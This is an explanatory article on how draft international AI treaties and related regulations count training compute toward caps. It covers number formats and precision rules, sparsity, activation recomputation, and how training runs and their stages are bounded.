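# How draft international AI treaties count training compute

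## What a training compute cap is and which draft treaties contain one

A training compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, several groups of researchers and campaigners have published draft international agreements built around such a cap. No such treaty is in force. The drafts set exact limits, most often 10^24 or 10^27 operations, but differ considerably in how fully they define which operations count. Whether a model exceeds the cap can depend on whether the count includes every stage of its training, or the training of an earlier model.

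### Operations and the stages of training

Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of individual additions and multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as 990 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need about twelve days. Real training takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and reach only a fraction of their peak speed. This fraction is called utilisation.

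A model like those behind ChatGPT consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of a broad dataset, mostly text. The forward pass runs the model on an input, and the backward pass uses the result to compute how the parameters should change. Both passes are arithmetic, and a large model goes through them for trillions of fragments.

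Everything after pre-training is post-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning an AI model produced it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Many developers do no pre-training themselves and start from a base model that someone else has released.

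Every stage of training uses computing operations, though some of them may have taken place years earlier at another company. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a laboratory pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trains it with 8 × 10^22. Each run is below the cap if counted separately, but the total of 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds it.

### Why drafters cap operations and not capabilities

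Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They write that they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the trained system. But nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before the system exists, and by then it is too late to ban its creation. The number of operations in a training run can be estimated in advance. It depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the training method, which a developer has to settle at least roughly before paying for the run. An inspector can therefore see the estimate beforehand and stop the run if it exceeds the agreed figure.

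MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists a few more reasons to cap training compute, adapted from a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues. Training compute correlates reasonably well with capability, it tracks what a developer spends, and outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips.

Numerical caps have precedents in arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships. Scher and colleagues argue that numbers prevent the disputes that arise when states read a qualitative phrase differently. This is true only if the parties also agree on how to measure, so a cap on training compute needs a clause defining how to count it. The Washington negotiators needed such a clause because a ship displaces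 more water when it carries a heavier load. They defined "standard displacement" as that of a ship fully manned and equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water.

The number of operations used in training is a rough proxy for a model's capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that more recent data point to a faster fall. At a factor of three a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed to the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models. Post-training adds more uncertainty, because researchers have studied the link between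 compute and capability much less closely for these later stages than for pre-training.

The drafts usually deal with improving algorithms by allowing the threshold to change. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better training algorithms, so that the capability gained from a given number of operations changes less. They acknowledge that a paradigm needing far less computation would defeat their agreement. No one knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI calls the choice of 10^24 operations a gamble that this much training, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, will not be enough.

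That uncertainty is a reason to set a lower cap, but a higher cap is easier to enforce. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews ways of finding undeclared data centres and concludes that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s in an ordinary-looking building could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within weeks. MIRI accepts this drawback and gives ease of monitoring little weight in choosing its cap.

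### Prohibitions and duties

A training compute cap bans training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. Other thresholds allow training above them but require the developer or its government to do something first, such as report the run or obtain a licence. Most of the drafts have both a cap and a lower threshold at which these duties begin.

The MIRI draft sets two thresholds for training compute. Below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, nobody has to report a training run. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run to an international technical body before it begins, and provide an estimate of the total FLOP and access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing. The technical body may then ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause. Above the Strict Threshold of 10^24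 FLOP, the draft prohibits the run unless the technical body has authorised an exception for a use such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

A limit on hardware supports these limits on total training compute. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. At peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach even the lower figure by accident.

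A cap requires a more exact count than a reporting threshold. A developer unsure whether a run will cross a reporting threshold can report it anyway and lose some time on paperwork, but near a cap the only cautious option is to train a smaller model. A wrong count can also have far more serious consequences at a cap. Under Article II of the MIRI draft, the parties are to assume that unauthorised development in violation of the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains that Article XII allows states to respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military operations. A disagreement about whether to count the base model's compute could therefore become a disagreement about whether a state has committed the most serious breach of the agreement.

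### The drafts and their numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which Akash Wasil also worked on. Under this Miotti-Wasil draft, states would prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and developers of systems above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as third-party audits. Development below the Danger Threshold would continue as usual, according to the companion paper *Taking control* (2023). The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

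The Miotti-Wasil draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and bases both thresholds on "the compute required to develop" a system. The word "develop" presumably excludes the operations used to answer users, but the draft's definition of compute includes the resources used to deploy and run models as well as to train and validate them. No article lists which stages of training count toward the total. The ban also covers finished systems, since states must prohibit their possession and use as well as their development. By later estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was already past 10^25 FLOP, so the draft would have outlawed a product in daily use.

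The ban in the MIRI draft, published in November 2025, applies to training runs, so people may keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is mainly meant to prevent large modifications to these models. The draft contains some counting rules, since it defines FLOP, training run, pre-training and post-training, but Scher and colleagues leave much of the technical detail to annexes that have yet to be written and describe their numbers as best guesses.

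Several versions of this text are in circulation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three thresholds as the November 2025 draft. Its definitions of FLOP and of the kinds of training are also the same, except that they say "Treaty" instead of "Agreement". A 15-member council with seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council replaces the American-Chinese one, and a run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, whereas the November draft requires written approval from both inspectors. MIRI's summary of May 2026 repeats the three thresholds. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a conference version that restates the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 and refers readers to the full report for the treaty text, so the November 2025 definitions are still current.

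In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a training cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and a second limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of running a model. Training runs above 10^25 FLOP would go into a government register. The essay outlines an international agreement but contains no treaty articles. Even so, its appendix on "compute accounting" covers more computation than the definitions in either draft treaty. The total includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the training of the teacher model.

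The draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also uses a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. It would found a multinational project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Member countries could train a model above the threshold only with the project's approval, and under oversight to verify that the model does not become able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project itself would train far larger models, so the threshold would protect its monopoly without halting AI development. The treaty does not say how to count compute towards the threshold.

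| Text | Prohibited above | Duties above | Counting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti-Wasil draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Defines the operation; no list of stages |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Defines the operation, the training run and post-training |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model | 10^25 FLOP | Appendix covering data preparation, fine-tuning and distillation |
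| Forethought | 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval | Oversight of any approved run | None |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify a compute limit. Two of those are the MIRI draft and Aguirre's essay. The third is *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI that Miotti also co-wrote. It sets a ban at 10^27 FLOP and requires licensing from 10^25. The fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets a ban at 10^25. The other four proposals deal with verification and do not set a number.

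An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes a treaty proposal by Bilge that reserves models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory. It also mentions a framework by Cass-Beggs and colleagues that draws the line at a "tolerable" level of risk and gives no number. Risk is closer than compute to what people care about, but a state cannot measure it before training starts.

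### The caps against existing models

The strictest caps are well below the amount of compute developers already use. Scher and colleagues compare their Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier in 2025, and they used about four and five times the limit. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI reports an estimate of about 30 above 10^25 as of 2025. These totals are cumulative, so they can only have grown by late 2026. It is harder to establish how far the newest models exceed the limit, because many developers do not publish their figures.

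MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. A cap at that level would bind university consortia and small companies as well as the few frontier firms, so many parties would need to know how to count training compute. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would bind only developers able to pay for a thousand times as much computation.

The most detailed counting rules come from domestic law and apply to thresholds that trigger duties rather than prohibit training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and take on further safety duties, but may still train the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include an annex on which operations to count and how to estimate them. The study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre,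 covers the same questions at greater length. A treaty drafter can borrow from both, but would first have to decide whether an estimate good enough for a notification is also good enough for a ban.

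## Choosing the unit: which operations count and at what precision

A treaty that sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to define what counts as one FLOP. Chips can do the same arithmetic on longer, more precise numbers or on shorter, less precise ones, and the existing texts count these operations in incompatible ways. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers. If every operation counts once, the run is below a cap of 10^24. Under the MIRI draft, it probably counts as 1.6 × 10^24 and is illegal.

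### Number formats

A chip stores each number as a row of bits. In a floating-point format, some bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent, which sets the position of the point. The 32-bit format (FP32, or single precision) keeps about seven decimal digits, and FP16, or half precision, keeps about three. BF16 is also 16 bits long but gives up some of FP16's precision to cover the same range of sizes as FP32. An 8-bit number (FP8) has only one or two reliable digits, and the 4-bit format on recent Nvidia chips has fifteen different values, from −6 to 6. To make 4-bit numbers usable, the chips give every block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor, a scheme that Nvidia calls NVFP4.

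Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can process more of them at once. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule that halving the length of the numbers doubles the operations per second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips follow this rule. *SNIP* (2026), a paper on mixing formats in training, puts their 4-bit speed at twice their 8-bit speed and four times their BF16 speed. Newer chips depart from the rule. Blackwell Ultra does 5 quadrillion operations per second in 8 bits and 15 quadrillion in 4 bits, three times as many. Its successor, Rubin, goes from 4 quadrillion in 16 bits to 17.5 quadrillion in 8 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*.

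### The formats developers train in

In 2025 Erben and colleagues described 16 bits as the industry standard, at least among developers who publish their methods. By then DeepSeek had already trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 largely in FP8. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) credits DeepSeek with being the first to use its type of 8-bit training successfully at that size. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) still treats BF16 as standard practice, and 8 and 4 bits as more aggressive options that save more but may keep training from converging.

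Four-bit training went from a mid-sized test to very large models in less than a year. In September 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with results close to those of an eight-bit run. Nvidia then used the four-bit format to train the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and, by June 2026, the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which it trained on 20 trillion tokens.

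In practice, a "4-bit" run is a mixture of formats. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, and training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. When they left the last 15% of the layers in BF16, training stayed stable for a trillion tokens. Nvidia also kept the last 15% of Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with several other parts, in a format with more bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small language model, lists three formats in one run: 4-bit inputs for most matrix multiplications, BF16 for the stored weights, and FP32 for summing the corrections to the parameters. That run was only about 20% faster from end to end than a BF16 run, a far smaller gain than the chip's 4-bit speed would suggest.

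A released model's format does not reliably show the format used to train it. DeepSeek lists the base models of its V4 series as 8-bit and the finished ones as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit. The technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, mentions "quantization-aware" training, in which the developer rounds parameters to 4 bits so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding. The arithmetic may still use more bits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is rumoured to have been trained in 4-bit, but *Practical FP4 Training* notes that no public documentation exists. A counting rule that depends on the training format therefore needs records that outsiders usually lack.

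### Five texts, four units

The Miotti-Wasil draft defines FLOP as 32-bit floating-point operations. Read literally, this excludes operations in any other format, so a 16-bit training run would count as zero and the cap would ban almost nothing that developers do today. That is very unlikely to be the intent. A charitable reader would treat FP32 as a unit of conversion, counting a 16-bit operation as half and an 8-bit operation as a quarter.

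Scher and colleagues take half precision as their reference. Their draft counts either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the total number in the format used, "whichever is higher". If equivalence goes by bit length, a run of N operations on numbers b bits long counts as

max(N, N × b/16).

The count can therefore be higher than the raw total, but not lower. A 32-bit run counts double, and using fewer than 16 bits doesn't reduce the count.

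The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", with no adjustment for precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its wording is still useful to drafters because it covers integer operations.

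The table shows what each rule makes of N operations, assuming that the length of the numbers going into a multiplication determines the format.

| Rule | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti-Wasil draft, read literally | 0 | 0 | 0 | N |
| Miotti-Wasil draft, read as a conversion | N/8 | N/4 | N/2 | N |
| MIRI draft, by bit length | N | N | N | 2N |
| Commission guidelines and JRC study | N | N | N | N |
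| Executive Order 14110 | N | N | N | N |

These differences can decide whether a real model would be legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times their cap. The Miotti-Wasil cap is also 10^24 FLOP, but the same run falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^23, when its operations are converted from 8 to 32 bits.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is an even closer case. It uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, so at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its pre-training took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. If all of them were 4-bit, the converted total would be about 8.3 × 10^23, and the model would be legal. But if just over 7% were 16-bit and the rest 4-bit, the total would exceed 10^24. An inspector applying that rule would need to know the format used in every part of the run.

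### Three meanings of "equivalent"

The MIRI draft does not define "equivalent operations". The text best supports converting between operations by bit length, because the same article rates chips by multiplying their speed by the bit length of the numbers they multiply. On that reading, a 32-bit operation counts as two FP16 operations.

A party could also argue that two amounts of arithmetic are equivalent if a chip needs the same time for both. The conversion rate would then depend on the chip and on which of its circuits did the arithmetic. Rubin's listed speed in FP16 is 4 quadrillion operations per second. That is about 31 times its listed speed for ordinary FP32 (130 trillion), 10 times that for 32-bit matrix multiplication (400 trillion), and twice that for TF32 (2 quadrillion), a format that occupies 32 bits but multiplies at lower precision. A run of 10^23 operations in a 32-bit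 format could therefore count as 3.1 × 10^24, 10^24 or 2 × 10^23 FP16 operations.

Equivalence might instead refer to the effect on the model. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in FP16, so one FP32 operation would count as roughly one FP16 operation. A good argument against this reading is that the conversion would hardly ever change the count, so a clause that offers a choice between two figures would have little purpose.

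Below 16 bits, the parties have little to dispute because the raw total is higher than the equivalent under all three readings. But short-format runs still use longer formats for some operations. Matrix multiplication repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which chips often keep in a longer format so that rounding errors do not build up. NVIDIA describes its older Volta chips as using FP16 "with FP32 accumulation". In such a multiplication, half the operations are 16-bit multiplications and half are 32-bit additions. If the MIRI rule weights each operation by its own length, N operations count as N/2 + N, or 1.5N. The draft prevents this for chip ratings by specifying the "bit length of the multiply input", and adding the same words to its definition of FLOP would fix the problem there.

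The draft also leaves open whether "whichever is higher" applies to a mixed-precision run as a whole or to each part. If half of a run's N operations are 8-bit and half are 32-bit, the FP16-equivalent of the whole is N/4 + N, or 1.25N, which is more than the raw total of N. Taking the higher figure separately for each half gives N/2 + N, or 1.5N. The phrase "total operations" fits the whole-run reading slightly better, but it would be safer to specify the method in an annex.

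### Equal counting or weighting by length

The case for counting all formats equally is that the cap uses operations as a proxy for capability, and the evidence so far is that capability depends much more on how many operations a developer performs than on how many bits each number has. Erben and colleagues make this point for 32 and 16 bits, and Nvidia's results extend it to 4 bits. At three points in the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's engineers switched a copy of the model to BF16, a 16-bit format, and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The average difference in training loss (the model's prediction error) was below 0.4%. That comparison covers only short stretches of BF16 training, but Agrusa and colleagues compared complete runs of a trillion tokens and found gaps of less than 1.2% for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one.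 Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a 1% gap in loss can be equivalent to considerably more than 1% of the compute. Even so, the difference is far smaller than weighting by bit length would imply, since that would count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

Weighting also gives developers an incentive to switch to lower-precision formats, which the MIRI rule would remove. If the Miotti-Wasil draft is read as a conversion, a laboratory that moved from 16 to 4 bits could perform four times as many operations under the same cap and get nearly four times the useful training.

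The best argument for weighting operations by bit length is that it makes inspection easier. An H100 does about 1 quadrillion operations per second in 16 bits and 2 quadrillion in 8, so its speed multiplied by the bit length is the same in both formats. Under a weighted count, an inspector who knows how many H100s a laboratory used and for how long can calculate a ceiling on its training compute without knowing which of the two formats it chose. If all operations count equally, the inspector has to assume the laboratory used the faster 8-bit format unless it can prove otherwise.

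The MIRI draft uses both methods. It weights operations by bit length when rating chips, but does not discount shorter operations when counting training compute. Its limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities is therefore looser than it looks. Using 8-bit operations, those chips could reach 10^24 operations in about a year, half the time they would need with 16-bit operations. The rating is also ambiguous for newer chips, whose speeds do not always double when the bit length halves. Blackwell Ultra is rated at 60,000 based on its 4-bit speed but 40,000 based on its 8-bit speed, and the draft does not specify which to use. The limit of 253,440 therefore allows four of these chips under the first rating or six under the second.

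Counting 32-bit operations double is harder to justify by capability, but it would block one form of evasion. Programmers can sometimes pack several short numbers into one long number and multiply them all in a single operation. If every operation counted equally, this would reduce the total without changing the model.

### Integers and one-bit models

An integer format has no exponent, so arithmetic on integers is not floating-point arithmetic. Agrusa and colleagues list two methods, SwitchBack and JetFire, for training language models with 8-bit integers. A developer using them could argue that most of the run contains no FLOP. The MIRI draft's wording could support either side of that argument, because the unit is called "floating-point operations" but the definition refers to "the number of mathematical operations done". The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical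 operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which excludes purely integer arithmetic. The Commission's instruction to ignore precision mentions only floating-point precision.

This route is unattractive on Nvidia's latest chips. Rubin's listed speed for 8-bit integers is 250 trillion operations per second, a seventieth of its speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Other chips have faster integer arithmetic, though, and a manufacturer could bring back fast integer arithmetic if a treaty made it valuable. Adding "integer or" before "floating-point operations", as the Executive Order did, closes the loophole without any drawback.

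Very short formats also make it harder to say what an operation is. BitNet, a design discussed by Erben and colleagues, restricts each weight to a single bit, so a chip can replace most multiplications with additions. They recommend counting the operations actually performed, and suggest that the estimate for such a model could fall from six operations per parameter per token to as few as 0.16. But they get 0.16 by dividing six by the energy saving, a factor of about 38. That weights operations by energy, which conflicts with their rule of counting them equally. If BitNet removed every multiplication and kept every addition, counting operations equally would only halve the estimate, to three. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 19, so a treaty that relies on "actual operations" should say that an addition counts as one operation, however little energy it uses.

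### Operations that sparse hardware skips

Many models skip part of their arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called "experts". Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token and does no arithmetic with the rest. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, and the MIRI draft's phrase "operations done" implies the same count.

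Some chips also skip individual multiplications. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and the chip skips multiplying by them. Manufacturers still include the skipped multiplications in the advertised "sparse" speed. For Blackwell in 8 bits, Nvidia lists 5 quadrillion operations per second without sparsity (the "dense" speed) and 10 quadrillion with it, but the chip performs only half of the operations in the higher figure.

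An inspector who estimates a run's compute from chip speeds can easily double the count by accidentally using sparse speeds. *Practical FP4 Training* lists the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, at up to 1,440 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. That is exactly 72 times one chip's sparse speed, and twice what the rack can do in ordinary dense training. Scher and colleagues guard against this error by rating chips at their "non-sparse" speed.

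Erben and colleagues are less clear. They include only operations on non-zero parameters when counting from the model's design, but say to substitute the corresponding peak speed for this kind of sparsity when counting from the hardware. If that means the sparse speed, the hardware count includes the skipped operations and the two methods differ by a factor of two.

### Repeated forward passes

Developers also perform some operations twice. During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing all of them for a large model can take more memory than the chips have, so developers usually rely on activation recomputation, discarding some of the activations and repeating that part of the forward pass when the backward pass reaches it.

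A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a forward and backward pass together take about six. Recomputing the entire forward pass raises the total to eight, an increase of a third. Many developers recompute only part of it. DeepSeek's V4 report describes software that gives the company's engineers fine control over recomputation, so the number of extra operations varies between runs.

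The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of the count. The Miotti-Wasil draft does not mention it. Recomputation seems to count under the MIRI draft, because a repeated operation is still an operation "done". If so, a 16-bit run of 8 × 10^23 operations would reach about 1.07 × 10^24 with full recomputation and exceed the draft's cap.

Leaving the repeated pass out of the count suits the purpose of a cap better. The pass produces the same activations as before, so it adds nothing to the model's capability, and counting it would force a developer with less memory per chip to train a smaller model. But measurements taken from the chips include the repeated operations, and an inspector needs the training code to subtract them. Inspectors already get that code under the MIRI draft, so an exclusion would be workable there.

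## Deciding what belongs to one training run

Once the parties agree on what one operation is, they still have to decide which operations to add together. Training a large model is rarely one uninterrupted calculation, because engineers run small experiments beforehand, stop when chips fail, go back to an earlier state when the model gets worse, and sometimes train several versions side by side. A laboratory that performed 2 × 10^24 operations in a year might describe them as one run, which exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP, or as three runs that each comply with it.

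### The MIRI definition, phrase by phrase

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples include every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning, as well as self-play (a model learning by competing against itself), curriculum training (a model working through material in a planned order) and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters".

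"Any computational process" covers training for any purpose, by any owner and on any number of chips, so a party can't escape the cap by calling its run academic or military. But the draft has no rule for where a process begins or ends, and without one nobody can add up its operations. It is also unclear whether every operation in the process counts or only those that do the optimising. For example, engineers often interrupt training to test the model on held-back examples, and these tests happen within the process but change no parameters.

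The words "an AI's parameters" tie the run to a single AI, which matters when a developer trains many models at once. The draft defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network" and gives weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts, as examples. A system that isn't a neural network therefore has no parameters in this sense, and the cap doesn't apply to it. This is probably an oversight, because Scher and colleagues define AI very broadly out of worry that a narrow definition would encourage researchers to develop new kinds of systems outside it. Replacing "a neural network" with "an AI system" would make the two definitions consistent.

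Nearly all large models learn using gradients, which the backward pass computes. A gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction of change that would reduce the model's error. An evolutionary method needs no gradient because a program makes random changes to the parameters, runs the model with each change, and keeps the ones that help. The words "or other search/learning methods" bring such methods under the cap, so training without a backward pass does not avoid it.

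Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the size of each correction to the parameters. The qualifier "that update parameters" excludes very little, because developers usually test a hyperparameter by training a model with it. It might exclude a search for the best settings for running a finished model.

The definition is about processes, but the agreement's notes and summary are worded as if the cap applied to a model. The notes describe the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", and in MIRI's summary the agreement prohibits "any training" above 10^24 FLOP. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit similar to MIRI's and also applies it to the compute used for training an AI. If the cap applies to all the compute used to train a model, the boundary between one run and the next hardly matters. But the articles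 prohibit runs, and a state accused of a breach would rely on the articles.

### Compute "required to develop" a system

The Miotti-Wasil draft mentions a training run only once, in an article on emergency plans, and doesn't define the term. Its cap depends on "the compute required to develop" a system. "Required" could mean the compute the developer used or the minimum that would have been enough.

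Suppose a laboratory uses 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and then shows that, with better settings, 8 × 10^23 would have produced an equally good one. The model is illegal if the treaty counts the operations actually used, but not if it counts the minimum needed. Article III gives some support to counting the minimum, because it predicts that dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time" as algorithms improve. Article IV supports counting actual use, because it has states practise stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the threshold, and a run can cross a threshold only by using operations.

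Counting the minimum compute needed to train a model would be unworkable. Nobody could establish that minimum without retraining the model in many different ways, and it would keep falling as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a model that needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP at first would need less than 7 × 10^23 a year later. Since the draft also bans possession and use, the same model would change from illegal to legal without becoming less capable.

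The better reading counts the compute the developer used, but "develop" is broader than "train" and could include every failed experiment. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends a roughly similar count, which includes all the compute a project used except what went into existing open resources or into activities meant only to reduce risks to society.

Counting all research and development compute would give a far higher total than counting only the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, data generation, basic research and models the companies never released.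 If operations were proportional to spending, this broader count would multiply a developer's total by between four and ten. The true factor is probably lower, because chips stand idle more often during experiments and much of the research serves more than one model. Even at a factor of four, a laboratory under a cap of 10^24 operations would have to keep its final run below 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

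### Three tests for an operation

Under the MIRI draft, an operation counts if it belongs to a process that optimises parameters. The European Commission uses a broader test for its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In its guidelines, it tells developers to include in the cumulative total, as a general rule, all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For models below the higher threshold, it counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so the same operation can count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

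In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. They call this inclusion by default, but the default is weaker than it sounds, since a computation that meets neither condition is excluded. They added the second condition because some inputs are of little use for training any other model. An ordinary dataset can serve many models, so they don't count the compute used to prepare it toward any one of them.

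The tests differ in how they treat compute used to choose training examples. Suppose a developer runs a half-trained model on a million problems, finds the ones it gets wrong, and trains it on those. The forward passes that select the problems change no parameters. They count under the Commission's test because they improve the model, and under Erben and colleagues' second question because the selection depends on the model's current state. Under the MIRI draft, they count only if selecting examples is part of the process that optimises the parameters.

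Suppose the developer uses an older model to filter the whole dataset once, before training begins. Erben and colleagues class this compute as data preprocessing and exclude it. It also seems to fall outside the MIRI definition, but it probably counts under the Commission's general rule, because better data makes a better model.

The Commission's test best fits the purpose of a cap, which is to limit capability. It is also the hardest to enforce, because two parties can disagree in good faith about what contributed to a capability. An inspector with the training code can see which operations feed into parameter updates. The MIRI draft gives inspectors that code before a run above 10^22 FLOP starts, so Erben and colleagues' questions would suit that draft better than a general test of what contributed to capabilities.

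### Pauses, restarts and discarded branches

Under the MIRI draft, a pause doesn't split a training run in two. Article IV lets the technical body order a pause until the body considers it safe "for the training run to proceed", and a run that a state has halted for exceeding the thresholds may "resume" only with approval. Both phrases imply that the same run continues after the pause, so the operations before and after it belong to one run.

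The draft doesn't say how much may change in the meantime. The technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, but a developer that resumed training after six months with new data and a different method could plausibly call it a new run. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by considering the model's whole lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or someone acting for the provider.

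Restarts are harder to count. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. If the model then gets worse or the hardware fails, they reload the last good checkpoint and train from there. Suppose a run reaches 6 × 10^23 FLOP, goes wrong, restarts from a checkpoint saved at 5 × 10^23, and needs another 4.5 × 10^23 to finish. The operations that led to the final parameters total 9.5 × 10^23, but the developer performed 1.05 × 10^24, including the 10^23 it discarded.

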